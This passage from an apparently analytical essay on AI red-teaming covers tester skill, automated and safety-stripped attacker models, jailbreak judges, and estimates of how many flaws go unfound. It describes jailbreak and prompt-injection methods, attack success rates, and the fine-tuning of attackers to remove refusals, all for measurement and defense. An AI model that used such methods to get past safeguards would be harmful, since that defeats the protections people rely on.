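Dziemian and colleagues took this as a sign that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. But if roughly the same 50 people made the most attempts and had the most successes, they succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else. They had more successes because they each made about 60 times as many attempts. They may still have been more skilled if they spent more of their attempts on the hardest models.

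Crucible shows a similar pattern. The median user made 18 attempts, while one user made 37,698, or 18% of the total. About 41% of users never solved a puzzle. Only 2% of attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried, so many must have succeeded by persisting after repeated failures.

Knowledge of how models fail shows up more clearly in the kinds of attack people found. Among the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical texts that each worked in at least three scenarios. One person wrote every attack in the largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote a whole family alone. If the first person hadn't entered, the organisers might have missed a weakness that nine models shared, although someone else might have found it later.

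The number of successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the flattening discovery curve in the previous section, because the competition counted each new successful text, including variations on one that already worked, while the curve shows distinct flaws.

Success on an easy target also doesn't reliably predict success on a hard one. The researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on the other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that knew only the easier attacks could therefore report many findings on one model and none on another that a better team would have beaten.

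### When the target outgrows the tester

A red team can become less effective without changing, because developers keep releasing more capable models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this with language models as the testers. They paired 22 attacking models with 29 targets in more than 600 combinations, using four automated attack methods designed to imitate human testers.

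In the main experiment, the attackers tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, usually with up to 25 attempts at each. An attacker's success rate was the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. The researchers used the best of the four methods for each pair. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. For most targets, the success rate depended on the gap between the two scores. The researchers converted each score p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the ends of the scale, so that the step from 98% to 99% counts for more than the step from 50% to 51%. The gap is then

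δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the median relation across targets is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

If the attacker and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%. To make a forecast for human testers, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula then gives these predictions:

| Target's score | Predicted success rate for a tester who stays at 89.8% |
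|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

A tester whose own score rose to 95% would still succeed 31% of the time against the 95% target. A tester who stayed at 89.8% would find far fewer of the target's flaws, even though the flaws would still be there. A developer that hired the same people every year could see its findings fall by two thirds and wrongly conclude that its models had become that much safer.

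The study's forecast for human testers is its weakest part, because every attacker in it was a model. A multiple-choice score is an odd measure of a person's talent for red-teaming, and people learn from one target to the next and can use the new models as tools. The researchers acknowledge that better attack methods would shift the curve. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them for safety.

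#### Results from 2026

Newer results support the warning about testers who stay the same better than they support the formula.

The clearest example comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed a collection of human attacks from the prompt-injection competition on GPT-5.6. None of them worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeded just under 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in the same competition scenarios. Someone who only replayed the old attacks would have missed these vulnerabilities. But the people who wrote those attacks would presumably have tried something new against GPT-5.6, so the result shows the limits of reusing old attacks more than the limits of the people who wrote them.

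*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes 40 attempts to repeat published attack techniques on newer models, all of which failed. Either the models had improved or the people repeating the attacks were less skilled than the people who invented them. The paper also cites Anthropic's figures for an automated attack on agents that use a web browser, which worked in 49% of scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Sonnet 4.6. Such a large drop in one generation is probably due more to specific safety work than to general capability.

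A model's capability alone has been a poor predictor of how hard it is to break. Across the 13 models in the prompt-injection competition, more capable ones tended to be slightly harder to break, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a graduate-level science test, yet attacks on Gemini worked 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was the hardest to break, as expected.

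In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), one automated attack worked at least 97% of the time on both the smallest and the largest models. However, size isn't the same as capability, and it's hard to tell which target is stronger from an attack that nearly always works.

The newest model is not always the hardest to attack. At the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. For the two methods used against all three, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1.

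Part of that increase may come from the tester, because Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by the time Fable 5.1 came out and never ran it on Fable 5. But a better attacker should have raised success rates more or less everywhere. Success with one-shot persuasion did rise, from 0.42% to 7.63%, but success on child-safety requests under the other method fell by nearly half. It is hard to explain both changes unless the target changed too.

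The formula is therefore not much use for predicting how many findings a team will make on a particular model, but it gives a good reason to reassess the testers' skill whenever the target model improves.

### Automated attackers as testers

A model that writes attacks has different strengths and weaknesses from a person. On Dreadnode's Crucible platform, users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Dreadnode makes tools for automated red-teaming, so it has an interest in this result.

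The comparison also mixes automation with persistence. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using automation, partly from the number of requests. They initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. In the final classification, automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones eight. If every attempt had a 2% chance of working, a tester making eight attempts would have a 15% chance of at least one success, while an equally skilled tester making 472 would almost certainly succeed.

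One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. On another puzzle, someone working by hand succeeded on the twelfth attempt with an imaginative change to the request. People who solved puzzles by hand were typically faster than those who automated them, but this may be because users had little reason to automate a puzzle they could solve in two minutes.

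OpenAI made a closer comparison by giving models scenarios from the prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it first, it did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained through practice against many models, did best.

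Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Their comparison couldn't have shown this, because it used scenarios fixed in advance, and a human tester who noticed a danger outside them would have earned no credit.

Automated attackers also differ in skill. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to make progress. Comparing them only on easy tasks would have made them look equally good.

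People and automated methods also find different kinds of problems. In their review of earlier work, Panfilov and colleagues note that people often miss strange-looking inputs that automated methods find by using a model's internal workings. But people have discovered several strategies that automated methods don't come up with by themselves, and some of these work on many models. An organiser who replaces people with an automated attacker may well get more findings but lose some that only people would have made.

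Automated attackers can also settle on a narrow class of attacks, as OpenAI's early attackers often did when trained against a single target. Training them against several targets with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied.

#### When the attacker refuses

Models with safety training may refuse to act as attackers. To avoid this, Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from their attacker models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, and Franco used open-weight models that had already been modified not to refuse.

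An attacking model's refusals can make the target look safer than it is if the organiser doesn't account for them. Suppose the attacker refuses 40% of its assignments and succeeds in 20% of the rest. The overall success rate is 12%, and a reader who doesn't know about the refusals will think the target resisted 88% of attacks. The attacker will probably refuse most often on the most dangerous topics, so the exercise will test the target least where a missed flaw would do the most harm. A report should therefore count the attacker's refusals separately from its failures.

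Outside testers are at a disadvantage because they generally have to use open-weight models, which are less capable than the leading ones. OpenAI could use an internal model without the usual refusals in some of its experiments. Franco's two attacker models were small enough to run on local hardware. A stronger attacker would probably have found more, so the success rates are better read as minimum estimates.

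#### From weeks to hours

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) claim that an AI agent can cut a red-team exercise from weeks to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, which built the agent. A tester describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attack methods, runs them, scores the answers and drafts the report.

The evidence is one case study on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks across 68 goals. The tester wrote no code, whereas getting attack software to run can otherwise take days.

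Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the case study was quick partly because it covered a limited set of methods and harms. From experience, they expect a full exercise to take days. They haven't tested whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would, and they warn that it may misunderstand the goal and that automated scoring can be biased. No human team did the same exercise for comparison, so the "weeks" in the claim is an estimate of how long such work usually takes.

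The headline success rate of 85% matches 573 findings from 674 attacks, but the results list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones. Llama Scout refused the other 253 attacks. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings came from refused attacks, the same number as were rated low in severity. Without those 152, the success rate would be 62%. That is still a bad result for the model, but a client who received all 573 findings would have to spend some of the time saved on sorting them.

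### Knowing the subject, the language and the people

The competitions barely tested subject knowledge. In the prompt-injection competition, for example, the organisers told participants which harmful action to aim for, and participants could ask a judge whether an attack had worked. By contrast, a tester who asks a model about nerve agents may have to work out from the answer alone whether it would help a terrorist.

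Producing a dangerous answer and recognising one are separate skills, at least for models. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the model that judged its attempts during the attack. Better judges led to more successes when only the judge's top-ranked attempt counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted. By the same logic, a tester who can't tell which of 25 answers is dangerous may report a harmless one and discard the dangerous one.

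Knowledge of people may matter more than knowledge of chemistry for getting a model to comply. The attacking models' success correlated more closely with their scores on social-science subjects such as psychology than with their scores on science and engineering. The correlations don't prove that psychological skill caused the success, since a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others. But they suggest that chemists, whom a team might need to assess a model's answers, might struggle to get those answers on their own.

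Poor recognition of successful attacks can add many false findings. Franco used a quick automated scorer to flag possible successes, then had a panel of five leading models check them. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the flagged answers in the best set of attacks but only 15.5% in the worst. Without a second check, most of the findings a team reported from the worst set would have been answers the panel considered harmless.

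Testers can also mistake successful attacks for refusals. When Franco's team read a small sample of confirmed successes in full, about a fifth began like a refusal or a safety lesson but then provided the harmful content. A tester who was in a hurry, or who didn't know the subject well enough to recognise that content, could easily have marked them as refusals.

Language and background should matter for similar reasons. A tester who doesn't speak Tamil can send a translated prompt, but won't notice an insult in the reply that any Tamil speaker would recognise. Some organisers have recruited testers with this in mind. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot exercise in which 457 participants attacked three models, and a challenge in Singapore on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages.

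Such events bring in people who would never apply for a job in computer security. But the events alone can't show how much testers' backgrounds contribute to the findings, because a crowd of 457 also makes far more attempts than a team of five. To measure that contribution, an organiser would have to give the same model, instructions and hours to groups that differed only in language or culture. Until someone does, the argument for varied teams relies mainly on common sense, though it seems quite strong.

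### What weak and uniform teams get wrong

Weak testers miss real flaws and may report false ones, and these errors can offset each other in the total. Suppose one team finds 12 real flaws in a chatbot. A weaker team finds five, and also reports seven confident but wrong answers as dangerous. Both reports contain 12 findings. The developer can remove the seven false findings by checking carefully, but this won't reveal the seven real flaws the weaker team missed, so the lasting effect of weak testing is to make the system look safer than it is.

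Even a strong team can miss flaws if its members all have the same skills. Suppose a chatbot has two flaws. Finding one requires knowledge of how models fail, and the other appears only in Tamil. Five jailbreak specialists, none of whom speaks Tamil, each have a 40% chance of finding the first flaw and no chance of finding the second. Together they have a 92% chance of finding the first. If the organiser replaces two of them with Tamil speakers who each have a 40% chance of finding the second flaw and no chance of finding the first, the team's chance of finding the first falls to 78%, but its chance of finding the second rises from zero to 64%. On average, the mixed team finds 1.4 of the two flaws, up from 0.9.

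The mixed team is worse at finding the first flaw, which matters if that flaw could help someone make a weapon and the second only makes the chatbot rude. An organiser who cares about one specific danger may reasonably hire five specialists, as long as nobody later uses their report as evidence about the rest of the system.

Tester skill also affects what automated red teams find. In the Llama Scout case study, Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so it could miss the same kind of harm in both roles.

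## Why the same attack can be scored differently

Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot explained how to make a poison, and a second team wants to check. The team can send the same prompt again to see whether it still works, ask another judge whether the saved answer is harmful, or repeat the whole exercise to see whether it leads to the same conclusion about the chatbot.

These checks can give different results. The saved answer may be plainly dangerous even if the prompt never works again. A prompt may work every time while two judges disagree about whether the answer does any harm. Two teams can agree about every answer but publish very different success rates because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

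### Sending the same request again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, with four temperatures and five random seeds. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and a seed is the number that starts off the random choices. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 attempts.

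Between 5% and 12% of requests got different labels when repeated at a temperature of zero, even though a model at that setting always picks its most likely next word and should give identical answers. This is probably because graphics chips don't always round numbers in the same way. The judge was also inconsistent, and in one model this was the only reason the labels changed for at least 9 of the 81 requests with changing labels.

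Copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label. None of the self-harm requests were that unstable, although there were only 15. Larsen suggests that models' answers vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Judges are probably inconsistent on the same requests, so the flaws hardest to reproduce may also be the ones people argue about most.

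The system may also have changed since the first test. A company can update the model or a filter behind a chatbot without changing the product's name, and testers who reach it over the internet may never find out. They can only infer a change from failed attacks. If an attack used to work 30% of the time, ten failures in a row are good evidence of a change, because that would happen only 3% of the time if nothing had changed. If the attack used to work 1% of the time, equally good evidence would take about 350 failures in a row.

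### One attempt or fifty

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of working at least once in 50 independent attempts.

Two testers can honestly report very different figures for the same flaw. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 1% of the time to each of 100 forbidden requests. A tester who sends each request once will report a success rate of about 1%. A tester who sends each request 50 times, and counts the request as a success if any answer is harmful, will report about 39.5%.

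Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the successes are spread over the requests. If one of the 100 requests always worked and the other 99 never did, both testers would report 1%.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much an attack's success rate can depend on the number of attempts and the environment. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every target had been equally easy and every attempt independent, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt, so some targets were presumably much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed all 200 times.

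More attempts can also change which attack looks best. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes such a reversal for attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and attributes it to some attacks gaining more from repetition than others.

### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) explains when it makes sense to compare two success rates. It treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for all patients with the disease.

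To define that probability, testers need a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which goals the attackers have, and the conditions they work under, such as what they know about the system. They also need a rule for combining attempts, for example that one success in 50 attempts is enough. In the exercise, a list of requests represents the attackers' goals, and a judge applies the definition of success, usually imperfectly.

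Two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the testers measured both accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found AI researchers making similarly mismatched comparisons between attack success rates.

In one published comparison, a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, while an older method called GCG succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation varies the model's settings without changing the request. For each request, its inventors took eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. For GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to the request, they judged only one answer per request.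 A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Generation Exploitation may be the better method, but these two figures can't show that, because one method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2 and took 49 answers under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer out of 49 rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to work at higher temperatures, while others went from practically never working to working occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a request that works occasionally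 will usually produce at least one harmful answer in 49 tries.

They also repeated 160 plain requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks. With 50 tries each at a very high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat. The earlier comparison had reported 88% for its best attack on that model, also with about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone who invents a sophisticated attack should check that it works better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

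The 83% success rate is less alarming than it looks, because some of the requests were harmless. They were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A chatbot that answers it does nothing wrong, yet the answer raises the success rate. Of the ten requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

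### When only the judge changes

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and answers the same and changed only the judge. They used Garak, a free program that sends known attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. Most of its built-in judges follow simple rules, such as looking for phrases that signal a refusal. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack, three times each, on Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, then had another language model, Grok-4.1, judge the same answers.

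Their disagreement measure, D, is the share of identical answers that two judges label differently:

D = answers with different labels / all answers

D was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories, above 50% in six, and 97% in a category called "Misleading". Random errors can't explain 97%, since two judges tossing coins would disagree only half the time. Garak's judge and Grok must have been applying nearly opposite rules in that category.

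Two judges can have a high disagreement rate (D) and still report the same success rate. If one judge marks ten answers out of 100 as successes and another marks a different ten, D is 20%, but both report a success rate of 10%. Their success rates can differ by at most D. Erez and colleagues report that success rates could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculated these margins from how often Grok disagreed with a third model, so the actual change may be smaller.

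Their proposed correction uses that third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier, which labels the answers in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the other judges' labels. Garak's judges agreed with the verifier 72% of the time, and Grok agreed 89% of the time. But Garak's judges did better in four categories, so the researchers suggest replacing them only where Grok does better. Agreement peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell slightly when Grok replaced Garak's judges in all 22 categories. Even the full replacement added only $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

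This method is weak because it measures "accuracy" as agreement with another language model, and models can share mistakes. The paper's first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. This is reassuring, but a second person from outside the project would have been a better check.

#### Different definitions of success

Judges can score the same attack differently because they measure different things. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences estimates how risky the answer is. The language model Qwen3 uses a scoring guide to judge whether the answer is specific and convincing.

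| Attack in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Automated rewriting with feedback (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under Qwen3. The researchers looked at 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. The classifier was not consistently more lenient than Qwen3, because it counted no successes for DeepInception.

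Human labels are the obvious standard for choosing between judges, but people also disagree with each other. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second. JADES's developers had collected the first set and had three people label each answer. The labellers' agreement was 0.823, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

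A judge's misses and false alarms can offset each other in the total, just as a weak tester's can. In the other set, people counted 73 successes among 330 answers, or 22%. Mu's figures imply that the judge from JailbreakBench, a standard collection of attack tests, counted 85, or 26%. But people had labeled only 55 of those 85 as successes. A developer who used this judge would get a reasonable estimate of the success rate, but would investigate 30 false findings and miss 18 real ones.

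#### How judge errors distort comparisons

If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still reports 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it catches fewer of the first system's harmful answers (a lower true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flags more of the second system's harmless answers (a higher false positive rate, or FPR).

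Repeated attempts make a false positive much more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently of one another. If a chatbot gives 50 harmless answers to a request, there is a 92% chance that the judge will flag at least one and count the attack as a success.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, in the original wording. With one answer per request, none of their three scoring methods counted a success. With 100 answers, keyword matching counted at least one success on every request, the classifier on 80% and Qwen3 on 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent text that contained a few words from the request. A researcher who read the answers informally estimated the real figure at about 42%, which suggests that repetition revealed real failures as well as producing false ones.

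### Repeating a whole exercise

To reproduce a success rate, a second team also has to copy the attack's settings, and published reports often leave some of them out. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the PAIR attack on Mistral-7B with nine combinations of settings, varying the instructions to the attacking model and the number of rounds it had to improve its prompt. The success rate ranged from 17% to 69% and averaged 39.7%.

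Someone promoting the attack would naturally publish the 69%, and a team that had to guess the settings would probably get a much lower figure. A persistent attacker could also do better than 69%, because different instructions worked on different requests. With three rounds each, the three sets of instructions together succeeded on 88% of requests.

Changing the settings can also reverse a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception on one model by 64% to 32%. When the researchers gave DeepInception five tries instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%.

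The rule for combining judges' votes can also determine which model looks least safe. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the study of three Claude models, five judges assessed the same 6,840 answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. If one vote is enough to count an answer as harmful, attacks succeed most often against Opus 4.8, at 10.39%, compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five judges must agree, Fable 5.1 has the highest rate, at 4.11%, which is three times Opus 4.8's 1.37%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

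Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the only judge in Feffer and colleagues' experiment with 45 sets of instructions. It used a different scoring guide there, but another judge might well have produced an overall success rate far above 17%.

The Claude study's totals fell when its judging rules changed. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and counted 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. The later version required at least four votes from five judges and counted 1,315 and 620.

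Rankings are sometimes more stable than this. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required a judge to return ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the attacks stayed in the same order. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so they attributed it entirely to randomness in the judge.

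The lower rates may not be closer to the truth, because an answer that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row. But the stricter rule applied to every attack, which may be why the order of the attacks stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues changed the settings in favour of one attack and against the other, so the change in order is not surprising.

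### What another team can check

A single recorded failure is usually quick to check. If the tester has saved the prompt, the full answer and the exact version of the model, another team can decide in a few minutes whether the answer is harmful, without repeating the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge the value of red-teaming as an "existence proof" and mainly criticize comparisons of success rates.

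Even a single failure can be hard to check if the record is incomplete. In June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that appeared to show Claude Fable 5 giving useful information about explosives and hacking. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. The product automatically switches to the older Opus 4.8 for some sensitive topics, so a user could easily credit an answer to the wrong model.

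Anthropic also said that the answers that did come from Fable 5 contained only general, already public information. By its definition, a real jailbreak has to get past the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a narrow definition. A log of which model wrote each answer would settle the dispute about where the answers came from, but people could still disagree about whether they counted as a jailbreak.

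To check a success rate, another team needs the whole procedure: the requests, the number of attempts, the settings of the attack and the model, the judge's instructions and the rule for combining results. Checking a ranking requires the same details for every model or attack on the list. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

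The Claude study's records include each judge's verdict on every answer they reviewed, so anyone with those records can recount the successes under a different voting rule without running new attacks. However, a recount will still miss any harmful answers that the automated scorer never passed to the judges.

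## What a clean report is worth as evidence

Comparing two separate reports on the same system can give some idea of how many flaws both teams missed. If most of one team's findings also appear in the other's report, there may be few left to find, but if the reports barely overlap, there are probably many.

Biologists use this reasoning, which they call capture–recapture, to count animals. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, a column on measuring security, explains it with frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, puts bands on them and lets them go. A week later they catch 62 frogs, and six have bands. About 10% of the second catch had bands, so the 41 banded frogs are probably about 10% of the frogs in the pond, which therefore holds about 424. If two catches of n₁ and n₂ have m animals in common, the estimated total is

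N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Geer recommends a version that works better for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 377 frogs. With only six recaptures, neither figure is precise.

The same formula can estimate the total number of flaws. In the 2026 experiment with forty penetration testers, the group without a language model found 62 flaws, the group with one found 104, and both groups found 46 of the same flaws. The estimated total is 62 × 104 / 46, or about 140. Together the groups found 120, so by this estimate they missed about 20. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 15 in either direction (95% confidence interval).

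### Why the estimate tends to be too low

A result from the same experiment suggests that 140 is too low. Yu and colleagues also ran the model on its own, which raised the number of flaws in their full catalogue from 120 to 128. The model found 22 flaws, including eight that all 40 people had missed. If the people had missed only 20 flaws out of 140, about three of the model's findings should have been new. Treating the 40 people as one catch and the model as the other, with 14 flaws found by both, gives an estimate of 120 × 22 / 14, or about 189 flaws. This figure is rough because it comes from a single run that never got past the firewall, but it suggests that the people missed far more than 20.

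The formula is only reliable if a team is equally likely to find each flaw. Suppose two teams each spend ten hours on the chatbot from the section on time limits, which had ten easy flaws and twenty hard ones. On average, each team finds 9.6 flaws, and 7.5 of them are the same. The formula estimates a total of 12, and the teams have already found nearly 12 between them, so their client would think the search was finished when 18 flaws remained. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy flaws, so it shows that the teams have found most of those but provides almost no information about the hard ones.

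Shared tools and training cause the same error. If both teams use a scanner that finds the same ten flaws and misses ten others, their reports will agree closely regardless of how many flaws the system has.

Other problems push the estimate up. Two teams that divide the target between them will have little overlap even if they find everything. False findings also inflate the estimate, because they are unlikely to match anything in the other report. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which uses the method to count links in a mathematical proof, shows that if one list is complete and correct but only three quarters of the other is correct, the estimate is a third too high. An error of this size is realistic for a client who doesn't check the findings, since Yu's reviewers rejected 25.5% of those submitted by testers with the model.

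Flaws outside the scope don't affect the estimate, however many there are. Neither team looks for them, so they add nothing to n₁, n₂ or m. The estimate of 140 therefore covers only the machines the testers were authorised to attack.

Geer also describes a method for hunts that remove each catch. If a hunt finds 78 frogs and an equally long hunt a week later finds 57, the pond started with about 78² / (78 − 57), or 290. A developer could use this method by fixing everything one round of testing finds and then running an identical round. However, easy flaws again make the estimate too low, because nearly all of them disappear in the first round. For the chatbot with 30 flaws, ten hours of testing before the fixes and ten hours after would again give an estimate of 12.

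### From software inspections to AI agents

Software engineers started using capture–recapture in the early 1990s to decide when to stop inspecting a document. At Bell Labs, it was meant to improve on a quota system that Geer describes, in which each reviewer of a software design had to find between a minimum and a maximum number of faults per page. Such a quota tempts reviewers to stop once they have found enough to pass. An early test of capture–recapture covered 13 review sessions, but nobody could tell whether the estimates were right because nobody knew how many faults the documents had.

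*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method on inspections of requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low.

They recommended a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form multiplies the number of flaws that only one inspector found by (k − 1) / k, where k is the number of inspectors, and adds the result to the number of flaws found. Ten paid professionals who tested a university network found 49 flaws, at least 39 of which had only one finder. The jackknife estimate of the total is therefore at least 49 + 0.9 × 39, or about 84 flaws, which would mean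 the testers missed at least 35.

In 2015, Geer proposed hiring three or more firms to test the same target separately, then applying the method to their reports. Geer hoped this would help settle whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes practically no difference if it has six thousand. The answer would be just as useful for chatbots, since developers spend much effort blocking individual jailbreaks.

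Crowdtesting companies, which pay large numbers of people to test software, have a similar problem. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a tool that treats successive batches of bug reports as catches and predicts the total number of bugs. In the paper's worked example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, and the tool predicts a total of 24.

Published uses in AI testing are few and recent. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, mentions one, VSAT, which estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. VSAT treats each angle from which the model examines the application as a separate catch.

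Theodoro used the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. The experiment replayed recorded sessions while the equipment that collected two of the logs repeatedly went down. A third record showed the state of the system at the end, so it missed actions that the agent had later undone. The 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs with all three records, but in only 10 with just the two logs. Those two logs had lost the same actions in the same outages, and the estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

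Nothing in the results revealed this kind of error. Theodoro simulated a one-fifth increase in the logs' loss of actions that the third record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before. Theodoro concluded that people have to check how the logs work, because they can't tell from the estimate whether it is wrong. The same is surely true of red teams. A reader who wants to know whether two teams were independent has to ask what tools, instructions and training they shared.

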